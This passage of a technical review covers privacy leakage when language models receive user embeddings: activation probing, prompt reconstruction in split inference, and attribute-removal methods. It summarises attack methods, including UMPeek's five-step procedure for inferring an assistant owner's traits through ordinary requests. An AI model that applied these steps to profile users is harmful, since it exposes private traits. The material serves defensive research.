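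The hidden difference was only weakly related to the difference in recommendations. For each combination of attribute and item type, the average correlation across the models was between 0.04 and 0.22. Some people received similar recommendations under both descriptions even though the hidden difference was comparatively large, so comparing only the recommendations would miss these cases.

The hidden differences were small, averaging 0.006 for gender and 0.023 for race in the film prompts. A probe can still detect an attribute reliably from small differences if they are consistent, for example if the word "woman" always moves an internal vector slightly in the same direction.

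Reducing the hidden difference didn't make the answers more alike. Lu and colleagues estimated the direction representing gender and removed it from the activations in the five layers most sensitive to gender. In the larger of the two models they tested this way, the hidden difference for films fell from 0.0011 to 0.00014, but the output difference rose from 0.36 to 0.76. In the smaller model, the output difference rose from 0.40 to 0.50 for films and from 0.38 to 0.59 for books. They also list three cases with the same pattern, but those figures are estimates, not measurements. Removing the direction may have disturbed other information the model needed to choose items consistently.

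These prompts state the attribute in words, so we would expect the activations to contain it. With an injected embedding, the model would first have to infer the attribute from behaviour. The experiment still shows that stable answers are poor evidence that the activations contain nothing about a trait. It also shows that a trait may still affect the answers even if the internal difference has shrunk.

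### When other machines run part of the model

Some systems split a language model between machines. A phone might run the first few layers and send the activations to a server, which runs the rest. The server never receives the prompt, but its operator has internal access. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) also lists other places an observer might collect information, including leftover data in a graphics processor's memory and the caches used to avoid repeating calculations.

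Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, tried to reconstruct text prompts from these activations. Their attacker sends known texts through the system, records the resulting activations, and trains a classifier to identify the token at each position. This works because each token affects the activation at its own position much more than the activations that follow. For example, changing "dog" to "cat" in a sentence caused a large difference in the activation at that word and much smaller differences at later positions.

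With unlimited queries, the attacks recovered more than 90% of the prompts' content, even when the attacker trained on a different kind of text from the target's. With few queries and no auxiliary text, accuracy was usually above 50%. Early layers were easier to attack than later ones, but *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* disputes the common assumption that deep layers are safe. Shuffling the internal data before sending it doesn't protect the prompts either, since the attack in *Hidden No More* reconstructed them almost perfectly from shuffled data.

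There is also a theoretical reason to expect such attacks to work on text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same internal vector at the last token. ("Almost never" means with probability zero over the model's random starting weights.) They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical.

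Their reconstruction method needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and repeats the search for the next position. It recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the activations determine the text, so the remaining difficulty is finding it efficiently.

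The proof doesn't cover soft tokens, because it assumes that the input comes from a finite vocabulary. The search doesn't work on them directly either, because there is no fixed set of soft tokens to try. An attacker who already had a list of customers' embeddings could try each of those. The method in *What Does the Server See?* (2026) gradually adjusts a set of continuous input vectors until they produce the observed activations. It might also work on soft tokens, but the paper's experiments used it to recover text.

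Images and speech are closer to behavioural embeddings, because they also enter a language model as vectors that match no word. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) presents two attacks on split models, one that aims to recover an image's pixels and one that aims to recover its meaning. Sepanta and Brutti (2026), in *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, used a classifier to look for speakers' attributes at several stages of systems that feed speech into language models. How much leaked depended on both the stage and the attribute.

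None of these experiments measured how well a probe could predict a trait from the deeper layers of a model that receives a behavioural embedding. Only Wu and colleagues injected vectors made from behaviour, and they measured recommendations. Hua and colleagues predicted personal traits from a model's activations, but their model had learned about its users during training. The work on split models recovered text or images, except for that of Sepanta and Brutti, who looked for traits in speech.

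An engineer who can record the soft tokens may not need the deeper layers to read the embedding. Soft tokens usually contain more numbers than the embedding they come from. In Wu and colleagues' system, an embedding of 256 numbers becomes three soft tokens of 3,584 numbers each. An expansion like this can keep all the information in the embedding, so a probe trained on the soft tokens of labelled customers would probably predict traits about as well as one trained on their embeddings. A company that sends soft tokens to a cloud provider should assume that it is also sharing the information in the embeddings.

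## What can be learned from the model's answers alone?

A stranger who messages somebody's personal assistant sees only its answers, not the embedding or the activations. The answers can still reveal something about the assistant's owner, because personalisation is useful only if it changes the answers. For example, if the owner's data changes which restaurants the assistant recommends, the recommendations are evidence about the owner.

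### How choices become evidence

Suppose the stranger asks the assistant where to take its owner for dinner, without mentioning diet, and it suggests three vegetarian restaurants. Suppose also that 5% of owners are vegetarian, and that an assistant answers like this 90% of the time for vegetarians and 15% of the time for other owners. The answer is six times as likely if the owner is vegetarian, so it raises the probability that the owner is vegetarian from 5% to 24%.

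A different task that also leaves diet open is a better test than repeating the restaurant question, which may get the same answer only because most of the good restaurants nearby are vegetarian. If the stranger asks the assistant to arrange catering for a meeting and it orders vegetarian food, and this order is also six times as likely if the owner is vegetarian, the probability that the owner is vegetarian rises to 65%. A third such choice would raise it to 92%. An order of roast beef would lower it, unless the stranger had asked for beef. None of the answers mentions the owner's diet, so a filter that checks each one for personal information could miss the leak.

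Conventional recommenders leak in the same way. In *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure*, Xin, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to infer a person's recent clicks from the items that a site showed them afterwards. They used logs from a news service and from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. On Zhihu, the network typically had to infer five clicks from the next ten items shown, without knowing whether the person had clicked any of the ten. They concluded that past clicks are at serious risk. Replacing some of the displayed items with random or popular ones reduced the leak but made the recommendations less accurate. The attack needs examples of other users' clicks for training, which an employee could probably get more easily than a stranger.

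*When Ads Become Profiles* analysed more than 435,000 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 people. Language models inferred their party preference, employment status and education from the adverts at least as well as human judges, and 223 times more cheaply.

### UMPeek: guessing and testing with ordinary requests

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called UMPeek that automates this kind of reasoning. The restaurant and catering example comes from that paper, but the probabilities were added here. The attacker is someone the assistant is supposed to deal with, such as a collaborator or a service provider, who has no access to the owner's account and knows nothing about the owner. They can send only ordinary requests for one type of task, and can't ask the assistant what it remembers. They see the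 text it returns and any visible actions, such as a booking.

The attack works as follows:

1. Before seeing any answers, the attacker lists the decisions that the task leaves to the assistant, such as the type of food.
2. The attacker sends a request and looks for decisions that the request left open but the answer settled. A vegetarian recommendation becomes the hypothesis that the owner is vegetarian.
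3. The attacker repeats the request to check that the choice was not a one-off.
4. The attacker then picks further requests from a fixed pool of ordinary tasks, preferring those for which the remaining explanations predict different answers.
5. At the end, the attacker keeps only claims that at least one concrete choice supports and none contradicts. If the assistant did not link its choice to the owner, the claim needs a second piece of evidence.

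Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on 16,323 cases from four public benchmarks, each with three memory systems, for a total of 48,969 evaluations. The attacker could send up to 16 follow-up requests. The researchers measured success by F1, which is 1 for a perfect attack. F1 is twice the number of correct claims, divided by the sum of the number of claims the attacker made and the number of true claims there were to find.

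UMPeek scored 0.619, and the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.100. The gap is partly because several of the earlier attacks try to extract stored text or hidden prompts, which are inaccessible in this setting. UMPeek scored between 0.467 and 0.817 in every combination of benchmark and memory system. The highest scores came from a benchmark of questions about past conversations. Answers to such questions may directly state what the assistant remembers, and a well-designed assistant would probably not answer them for a stranger.

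Most of the attack's success came from how it chose its follow-up requests. On a balanced sample of 3,072 cases, the first answer alone gave an F1 of 0.003. A fixed sequence of about 15 follow-ups raised it to 0.281, and the same number chosen in response to earlier answers raised it to 0.651. About 37% of the claims in the full attack's final list were still wrong.

The researchers then attacked three commercial memory services, run by Google, Amazon and the start-up Mem0. They gave each service invented conversation histories, checked which facts it had stored, and chose 20 of them as targets. With only three requests per target, UMPeek had an average F1 of 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best earlier attack. The advantage was clear for Amazon and Mem0, but for Google the margins of error overlapped. In one case, a request for lesser-known places in Iceland produced a list of spots suited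 to photography, from which UMPeek correctly inferred that the user liked taking pictures on holiday.

These figures apply only to facts that the service had kept. In a separate test, the personal assistant OpenClaw stored 28 of 206 facts about its invented owners. The researchers selected 25 of the stored facts, and for each one the assistant's first answer contained a choice that matched it.

### What the defences cost

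Li and colleagues tested three defences. PrivacyChecker checks whether the information in an answer is appropriate to share. The Theory-of-Mind defence assesses what the person asking could do with the answer. Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control works out what the assistant would have chosen without any personal data. If personal data changed the choice, it counts this as exposure, and it withholds further choices once the total exposure across requests passes a threshold.

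Each cell in the table gives UMPeek's F1, followed by the assistant's score on its own task. The task scores use a different measure for each benchmark, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Benchmark | PrivacyChecker | Theory-of-Mind | Counterfactual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 (multiple choice) | 0.324 / 0.664 | 0.445 / 0.682 | 0.260 / 0.482 |
| PersonaLens (everyday tasks) | 0.503 / 0.273 | 0.631 / 0.236 | 0.172 / 0.155 |
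| ETAPP (using software tools) | 0.421 / 0.118 | 0.454 / 0.390 | 0.280 / 0.356 |
| LoCoMo (past conversations) | 0.034 / 0.095 | 0.247 / 0.404 | 0.037 / 0.288 |

After 16 follow-ups, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much with PrivacyChecker as with no defence, and about 90% as much with the Theory-of-Mind defence. With counterfactual control, its average F1 was 0.187, about 38% of the undefended level. Counterfactual control balanced privacy and usefulness fairly well on the tool-using tasks, but it gave the lowest task scores of the three defences on the first two benchmarks. No threshold the researchers tried both stopped the attack and kept the assistant as useful as it was without a defence.

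That result is unsurprising because the choices that reveal the owner's preferences are often the ones the owner wants. Keeping a running total across requests also helped very little. On a smaller sample, removing the running total raised the F1 score only from 0.179 to 0.190, while removing the comparison with an unpersonalised answer raised it to 0.242.

A simpler measure is to tell the assistant not to mention personal details. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users who each had 80 conversations with an assistant that kept summaries of earlier ones. In 38% of its answers, the assistant stated or assumed a personal attribute that had come up only in an earlier conversation. Users often confirmed these details, so the stored record revealed more and more about them. A short instruction not to state or assume such attributes reduced this leakage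 to about the level of an assistant without memory, and kept most of the improvement that memory made to the answers. But the researchers measured what somebody could infer from the stored record, not from the answers, and an assistant that follows the instruction could still reveal that a user is vegetarian by recommending vegetarian restaurants.

### Traces of memories that the answer never mentions

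Information can also leak through the wording, length and format of an answer. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tried to tell which of 15 memories from a user's profile were in Claude Opus 4.6's prompt when it wrote routine texts such as emails. An attacker with access to the same model can generate many texts with and without a given memory in the prompt, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then works on texts the model writes for the victim.

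The trained classifier flagged 64% of the memories that were in the prompt and 32% of those that were not, a difference of 31.9 percentage points. For a language model that only looked for memories repeated in the text, the difference was 5.8 points. In one case, the classifier detected that the prompt contained a memory about reading two books on adoption, although the email it examined was about productivity at work and did not mention the books. Because false alarms are so common, a single text is weak evidence about whether a particular memory was in the prompt. At the simpler method's false alarm rate of 2.4%, the classifier found 14.0% of the memories, compared with 8.2% for the simpler method. The experiment covered only one user profile.

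Telling a model to keep something secret can make the secret easier to recover. In another test, Fairoze and colleagues put a two-digit number in the prompt and told the model to protect it. The model tended to avoid the number when a task called for two-digit numbers, and a decoder trained on such outputs could infer the number from its absence. The decoder got 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits right when the instruction was one line long, which is below the 10% expected from guessing, and 64% when the instruction was a long, formal confidentiality policy. This effect depends on naming a particular value as secret, so it probably doesn't apply to a user vector that nobody has described to the model in words.

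### Would these attacks work on a behavioural vector?

Li and colleagues attacked systems that stored memories as text or graphs, not as dense behavioural vectors. Two of the three research systems supplied remembered text, and the third supplied a graph of people, things and the relations between them. The histories given to the commercial services were synthetic. Fairoze and colleagues also worked with memories in ordinary language, as did Kaneko and colleagues.

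Li and colleagues argue that UMPeek does not depend on how a system stores its data, because the attack uses only the system's behaviour. This is a good reason to expect some of the result to apply to behavioural vectors. Tests by Kavuru and colleagues showed that these vectors also affect the output, so the information in them can leak through it.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker leak. The word "vegetarian" in a written memory has a general meaning that a language model can apply to restaurants, catering and birthday presents. Soft tokens trained to improve film recommendations may have no sensible effect on a catering order, in which case the attacker could not test a guess by switching to an unrelated task. The vector may also contain only a general tendency where a written memory states a fact, and UMPeek's score rewards recovering stated facts.

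How much a stranger can learn also depends on how strongly the vector affects the model's answers. In the restaurant example, each choice was six times as likely for a vegetarian, and two choices were enough to reach 65%. If a vector made each choice only 1.2 times as likely, the stranger would need about 20 choices that all pointed the same way. In practice it would take more, because weakly personalised answers often point the wrong way. Kavuru and colleagues found only a modest benefit from using the right user's vector, which suggests that many individual answers would barely change.

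The attack seems most likely to succeed within the task the vector was designed for. A film assistant's suggestions would reveal its owner's taste in films, from which an attacker could guess traits such as gender, as researchers already do from lists of recommended films. An attacker could also open several accounts, give each a known history, and train a classifier like that of Fairoze and colleagues on the answers. It is less clear whether a stranger could learn about the owner's health from a film vector in this way.

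### A leak through a user vector, but from the training data

The closest direct test of output leakage with a user vector is *Does Prompt-Tuning Language Model Ensure Privacy?* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-2, a small model that was already old. The researchers simulated an email service that suggests replies suited to each user. They counted how often each person used the 10,000 most common words and short phrases in the whole email collection. A small network turned these counts into 20 soft tokens, which preceded the incoming message. The researchers trained this network on replies from about 280 email accounts at a defunct company and kept GPT-2 frozen.

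To measure leakage, researchers planted the word "appendage" in 30% of one user's replies before training, where it made up 20% of the words. They then had the system write 500 replies with that user's vector and counted how many contained the word.

| Method of choosing words | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (always the most probable next token) | 41% | 35% |
| Beam search (keeps four candidate replies, using the output probabilities) | 68% | 53% |

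Someone other than the user can also carry out the attack. A colleague who has received many of the user's emails can estimate the word counts, then write similar emails from another account until the service computes a similar vector for that account. The leak grew as the colleague collected a larger share of the user's emails. However, the colleague needs a lot of access, and few real secrets would appear as often as the planted word.

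This leak came from the training data. The network was trained on the user's vector paired with replies full of "appendage", and it learned to produce soft tokens that made GPT-2 write the word. The vector triggered an association stored in the network's weights. The leak increased with more rounds of training, as would be expected from memorisation. If the service had computed a vector for a new customer without training on that customer's emails, the network would have had no such replies to memorise.

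When an assistant recommends vegetarian restaurants because its prompt contains a note about the owner's diet, the leak comes from the current input, and deleting the note stops it. If a leak comes from training data, deleting the user's vector is not enough, because the weights still contain what the model learned, and someone with a similar vector may be able to extract it.

Membership inference, or deciding whether a model's training set or prompt contained a given record, gives some idea of whether records are more exposed in a prompt or in fine-tuning data. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (2024) compared examples placed in a prompt with examples used to fine-tune the last layer of GPT-2. At one false alarm per thousand, the attack identified at least five times as many of the prompt examples as of the fine-tuning examples. A prompt has room for only a few examples, so each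 one probably has more influence on the output.

Soft tokens trained on a private dataset can also reveal whether a particular record was in that dataset, but the effect may be small. In *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025), an attack of this kind had an AUC of 0.561 on one dataset, where guessing at random would give 0.5. These soft tokens held instructions for a task, learned from many people's data, and did not represent an individual user.

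### Reading the prompt from output probabilities

Some recommenders ask a language model only whether a person will like an item, and it answers yes or no. That answer reveals very little, but the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before choosing one. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* describes an attack that uses these probabilities to reconstruct the prompt.

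The researchers adapted vec2text, the method for recovering text from embeddings. They used public ratings to build 1.5 million artificial prompts each for films and books. They ran these prompts through the recommender and trained a network to turn the resulting probabilities back into text. Given intercepted probabilities, the network proposes several versions of the prompt. The attacker runs each version through the recommender and keeps the one whose probabilities match best.

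The attacks targeted two kinds of recommender. TallRec receives only text, while CoLLM also receives soft tokens converted from a conventional recommender's user and item embeddings.

| Recommender and data | Items in the history recovered | Age and gender both correct |
|---|---|---|
| TallRec, films | 65% | 87% |
| TallRec, books | 35% | 83% |
| CoLLM, films | 51% | 50% |
| CoLLM, books | 26% | 28% |

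The 87% is for recovering age and gender that were stated in the prompt, not for inferring them from people's taste in films. Each prompt gave them after the fixed phrase "The user is a", and the attack learned to read that phrase. Where a dataset didn't record them, the researchers filled in random values. The attack recovered the history in the same way, from titles written in the prompt.

The attack's success depended heavily on how it was trained. Versions trained on general instructions recovered almost no titles and no correct profiles. The attacker's training prompts included 96% of the film titles in the test, compared with 83% of the book titles, which were also longer. Scores fell by 20% to 24% as the number of titles in the prompt rose from three to eleven. The quality of the recommendations mattered much less. When the researchers deliberately made TallRec's predictions worse,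 the attack still recovered 63% of the films.

CoLLM is the only one of these recommenders that received behavioural vectors, and it leaked less than the others. The researchers think the extra vectors interfered with the reconstruction. But CoLLM also used a different underlying language model, so the comparison can't show how much the vectors reduced the leakage. The attack recovered the text that accompanied the vectors, but the researchers didn't try to recover anything from the vectors themselves. The attack also requires the output probabilities, which a company can withhold from anyone who doesn't need them.

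### Finding out whose data is in the prompt

A recommender's prompt may contain other people's data as well as the user's own. Before asking for a new recommendation, some systems give the language model examples of what a few past customers watched and what the system recommended to them. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an outsider can tell if a particular person is among these examples. The attacker sees only the recommendations, but already knows what the person watched and what the system once recommended to them.

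The first attack is an ordinary request for recommendations that lists a person's history. If the model's prompt already contains that person's example, the model tends to repeat the recommendations from it. In one of the tests, the attack worked best when roughly six or more repeats out of ten counted as a sign of membership. The second attack replaces part of the history with very different items. The model tends to keep giving similar recommendations if the original example is in its prompt, and otherwise adjusts them to the altered history.

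Both attacks worked well on open models with film, book and beauty-product data. Asking the model directly whether it had seen a user with that history also worked well, until the researchers instructed it to answer "I don't know" to such questions. The same instruction told the model to vary its recommendations, but this only partly protected against the other two attacks. A second model that rejected recommendations resembling the examples helped in several cases, particularly for beauty products, and failed in others.

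The researchers also checked whether the models might have memorised these people's histories during their original training, since the datasets are public. They gave three models all but the last item of each person's history and asked for that item. The models named it for at most 0.22% of people in the film data and for nobody in the other two datasets, so the leak came almost entirely from the prompt.

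The attacker learns only that the system used this person's data, which matters little for a film service but could matter a great deal for a clinic. A similar test might identify the person behind a behavioural vector. An attacker who knows someone's history could check whether the recommendations from an unknown owner's assistant fit that person better than they fit others. He and colleagues did not try this, and their attacks rely on the model copying text from its prompt, whereas a behavioural vector contains no text.

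### The missing experiment

The evidence does not yet include a black-box attack on a deployed model that receives dense behavioural vectors. In such a test, the attacker would see only the model's answers about real users, and nobody would have written the trait being inferred into the prompt or planted it in the training data. Without that test, a company can't tell how many questions a stranger would need to learn a customer's age, or whether they could learn it at all.

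## Can sensitive attributes be removed from an embedding?

A payment company could try to remove gender from its vectors before sending its nightly file to the marketing firm. The vectors should still predict what people will buy, but a probe for gender should do no better than guessing. Researchers have tried this in three main ways. Projection deletes the directions associated with the trait from finished vectors. Adversarial training trains an encoder alongside a second model that tries to predict the trait, until that model fails. Distribution matching moves the vectors of different groups until they overlap. All three require many users whose trait is already known, because they use those labels to learn what to remove.

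### Deleting the direction that a probe uses

The best-known projection method comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. The weights of a linear probe form a vector w of the same length as the user's vector x, and the probe's answer depends only on how far x extends in the direction of w. Subtracting that part gives

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

The sum w·x′ is then always zero, so the probe gives the same output for everyone. Of all the projections that have this effect, this one changes the vectors the least. A different linear probe may still predict the trait from another direction, so the procedure trains a new probe on the altered vectors and removes its direction too. It repeats this until no linear probe predicts the trait better than a guess based on group sizes.

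In the film example, the probe for being under 30 had weights of 1 and −1. Suppose Ana and a new viewer, Dan, are under 30, and Chloe and another new viewer, Eva, are older.

| Viewer | Age | Vector | Probe's sum | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | under 30 | (2, 1) | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Dan | under 30 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Chloe | 30 or over | (0, 2) | −2 | (1, 1) |
| Eva | 30 or over | (0.5, 1.5) | −1 | (1, 1) |

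Before projection, the sign of the sum separates the two groups perfectly. Afterwards both groups have the same average, (1, 1), and a newly trained logistic regression gives everybody a 50% probability, so the procedure stops. But the trait is still in the vectors, because the younger viewers are at the two ends of a line and the older ones are in the middle. A probe that first computes how far the first number is from 1 gets 0.5 for the younger viewers, Ana and Dan, and 0 for the older ones, Chloe and Eva, which separates the groups perfectly.

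Ravfogel and colleagues found the same weakness in real data when they applied 35 rounds of projection to word embeddings to remove each word's association with men or women. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They had expected this, since the method aims to stop only linear probes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) shows that a single projection may not stop even linear probes, because a direction chosen to separate the points nearest the boundary can leave the rest of the two groups fairly easy to tell apart. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extends the repeated procedure to curved boundaries, again training a new classifier in each round.

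*Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) applies projection inside a language model that recommends films and insurance. The method takes the internal vector h that summarises the prompt and appends 4,096 numbers, computed as cos(Ωh + b) with random Ω and b and then rescaled. A linear probe on this longer vector can detect curved patterns, such as the one that separates Ana and Dan from the others. The method deletes the directions that such probes use, then keeps only the part of the projection that acts on the original numbers.

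That last step weakens the method in theory. If a probe relied partly on the extra numbers, the part that remains only shrinks the corresponding direction in h, and a new probe can compensate with a larger weight. Still, the method worked well against a newly trained neural network. On MovieLens, the distance between that network's AUC for gender and the 0.5 of guessing fell from 0.219 to 0.009. But the model then ranked the right film first only 39.7% of the time, down from 58.0%. When Cui and colleagues removed gender, age and occupation together, the figure was higher, at 56.1%, probably because this version included extra trained components meant to restore accuracy.

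Projection can also add information about the trait to the data. In the example, suppose an attacker knows everyone's age except Ana's. The only other viewer under 30 is Dan, at (0.5, 0.5), and the older viewers average (1, 1). Ana, at (1.5, 1.5), is closer to the older group, so the attacker guesses wrong. Projection made the two group averages equal, so leaving anyone out moves their own group's average away from them. In *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, Johansson (2024) proved that a classifier that picks the group with the nearest average never gets a left-out person right if the projection removes the difference between the group averages.

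If an attacker's predictions are always wrong, the attacker can recover the labels by reversing them. Johansson went further and recovered the labels without knowing any of them, by sorting the documents into two groups so that each document was as unlike the rest of its group as possible. This often reproduced the original labels perfectly, especially when the vectors had many more dimensions than there were documents. It worked even with random vectors and random labels, where the vectors contained no information about the labels before the projection. The problem does not arise if a company fits the projection on one set of people and applies it to others.

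### Training an encoder against a built-in attacker

A neural network that defeats a linear method could instead take part in training the encoder. Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, did this with a recommender called MultVAE. Its encoder f compresses the list of items a person has chosen into a vector z, and its decoder g rebuilds the list from z. They added an attacker, a small network h that predicts the person's gender y from z. Training then looks for

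min over f and g, max over h, of L_rec − L_adv

where L_rec is the error in the rebuilt list and L_adv is the attacker's error. This is the same kind of contest that trains the protective prompt of Hua and colleagues, except that it changes the encoder itself. A component between the encoder and the attacker, called a gradient reversal layer, lets both learn in a single training step. It passes z to the attacker unchanged, but multiplies the correction signal that comes back by −λ, so a change that would have helped the attacker becomes one that hurts it.

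After training, Ganhör and colleagues froze the recommender and trained a new attacker on it. They measured the attacker's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of women and the share of men it identified correctly. Guessing gives 50%. On a music dataset, balanced accuracy fell from 71.7% to 60.9%. On both the music data and MovieLens, new attackers consistently did better than the attacker used in training. With enough weight on privacy, the training attacker's score on MovieLens dropped close to 50%, but new attackers could still recover some information about gender. A company therefore can't use its training attacker to certify that the information has been removed.

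In *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024) gave the system one attacker for gender and another for age. On MovieLens, an attacker's average error for age was about 8.7 years, both with no protection and with only gender removed. Using both attackers raised it to about 10.1 years and hid gender slightly better too. On music data, the error for age hardly changed with any of these approaches, perhaps because people's listening revealed little about their age in the first place.

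Adversarial training can also run on people's own phones, so that nobody has to collect their histories. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each phone reverses the correction signal only when the attacker network has guessed its owner's trait correctly. The paper also reports a leak that doesn't exist in a central system, because the phones send a server updates for the attacker network that depend on the difference between the predicted and true trait. On MovieLens, a server could work out people's gender from these updates with up to 90% accuracy. Adding randomness to the attacker network reduced this to 58%.

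### Making the groups' vectors overlap

Adversarial training targets one attacker at a time. Distribution matching instead aims for P(u | woman) = P(u | man), meaning that any vector u is equally likely for a woman and a man. If this held exactly, no probe could predict gender from u better than by guessing. With real data, a method can only bring the two distributions closer and use a limited number of users to estimate the remaining gap.

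Some methods remove sensitive attributes after training, by adjusting the finished table of user vectors to minimise the sum of two terms. One term measures how distinguishable the groups are, and the other limits the damage to recommendations. In *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) repeated their earlier tests of two such methods. The first compares individual users and the second compares whole distributions. The table shows how well two attackers predicted gender on MovieLens. NDCG measures recommendation quality from 0 to 1, and is higher when the right item is nearer the top of the list.

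| Method | AUC, neural network | AUC, XGBoost | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.424 |
| Matching individual users | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.367 |
| Matching distributions | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.411 |
| Adversarial training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.425 |

XGBoost combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the third number is above 0.2. After the first method had matched individual users, XGBoost identified gender almost perfectly, far better than it had from the original vectors. On a smaller MovieLens dataset, the neural network's AUC was 0.50 and XGBoost's was 0.9997. A company that tested only with a neural network would have concluded that gender had been removed. XGBoost may have succeeded because the method left a consistent difference between the groups, which a threshold can detect even when it is tiny.

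The 0.39 in the third row is less safe than 0.5, because reversing that attacker's predictions gives an AUC of 0.61. Johansson's argument probably applies here too, because it requires only that the two groups have the same average. This method is attractive because it is fast, taking 27 seconds compared with almost two hours for adversarial training.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, match distributions during training, when the system can still learn from people's histories and repair some of the damage. They minimise

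L = L_rec + η Σᵢ W₂²(Pᵢ, P*)

where Pᵢ is the distribution of vectors in group i, P* is a common target, and η sets the balance. W₂² is the squared Wasserstein distance, the lowest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the women's vectors lie at 0 and 2 on a line and the men's at 4 and 6. The cheapest plan moves every point by 4 units, which gives 16. A target halfway between the groups has points at 2 and 4, and each group then has to move only 2 units.

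The system first trains for recommendations alone, then computes the target and pulls each group towards it, updating the target from time to time. Larger groups have more influence on the target, so they move less. A further term keeps the target spread out, because giving everybody the same vector would hide their gender but also everything else about them.

In a separate test on MovieLens, Feng and colleagues tried eight other kinds of attackers, whose balanced accuracy for gender after RAID was between 41% and 53%. These tests are valuable because the main attacker often scored exactly 50.0%, as would a classifier that had failed to learn and gave everybody the same answer. Results were weaker for 130,000 users of the music site Last.fm, where accuracy for gender fell only from 73.1% to 64.4% with one recommender. With another recommender, adversarial training raised the attacker's accuracy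 from 71.6% to 98.2%.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, deal with several traits by removing each one separately and then blending the results. For each trait, a small network q learns to predict the trait a from the vector u. The method then changes the vectors to reduce

average of log q(aᵢ | uᵢ) − average of log q(aⱼ | uᵢ)

The first part is high when the vector indicates the person's own trait, and the second is high when it indicates the traits of people in general. When the difference is zero, the vector no longer favours the person's own trait. The vectors must also stay within a fixed distance of the originals to preserve the quality of the recommendations. The method then takes a weighted average of the versions, with weights chosen so that the result reveals as little as possible about all the traits together. If a company later decides to protect another trait, it can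 reuse the versions it already has.

The weakness of blending is that each version it combines still contains the attribute removed from the other. Yu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the blend can be from the best joint solution, but not on how much it reveals. With one recommender on MovieLens, blending reduced the attackers' combined balanced accuracy for gender and age from 71.9% to 56.3%, while adversarial training reduced it to 46.7%. With two other recommenders, adversarial training reduced recommendation quality by about half, and blending reduced it by less than 5%.

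The next table compares the results for gender on the larger MovieLens dataset. Each study used its own recommender and scoring method, so NDCG is comparable only within a row.

| Study | Attack before | Attack after | NDCG before | NDCG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganhör and colleagues | 70.7% | 57.2% | 0.621 | 0.593 |
| Escobedo and colleagues, with age | 69.8% | 57.1% | 0.627 | 0.612 |
| Feng and colleagues, NCF recommender | 74.9% | 50.0% | 0.054 | 0.047 |
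| Yu and colleagues, NCF recommender | 76.1% | 47.5% | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| Li and colleagues, on phones | 70.3% | 51.4% | 0.390 | 0.352 |

The loss in quality ranges from about 2% to 13%, though the privacy protection may not cause all of it. When Ganhör and colleagues trained the ordinary recommender for as long as the protected one, its NDCG was 0.591, so the drop in the first row seems to come from training for too long.

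### Why a removed trait can come back

*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) tested how well removing sensitive attributes protects them from a determined attacker. "Overlearning" is a model's tendency to learn traits that its task doesn't require. For example, a network trained only to tell men from women in photographs also learned to distinguish races. An attacker using the network's internal vectors identified a person's race 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always choosing the largest group. Adversarial training reduced the attacker's accuracy to 53.3%.

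The attacker then "de-censored" the vectors by training a separate network to recognise race in other photographs, and a converter to turn each protected vector into the one that network would have produced. A probe trained on the converted vectors reached 59.4%, so the attacker recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that the protection had removed. On medical records, adversarial training barely worked. Accuracy in predicting the patient's age group fell only from 32.5% to 32.0%, while the model's accuracy at its own task fell by four percentage points.

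These tests used faces and medical records rather than behavioural vectors, and the removal methods were older. RAID's results against eight kinds of attackers suggest that better methods can stop more attackers. But the failure of every tested attacker does not prove that a trait is gone, and only a formal guarantee such as differential privacy limits attackers that nobody has thought of.

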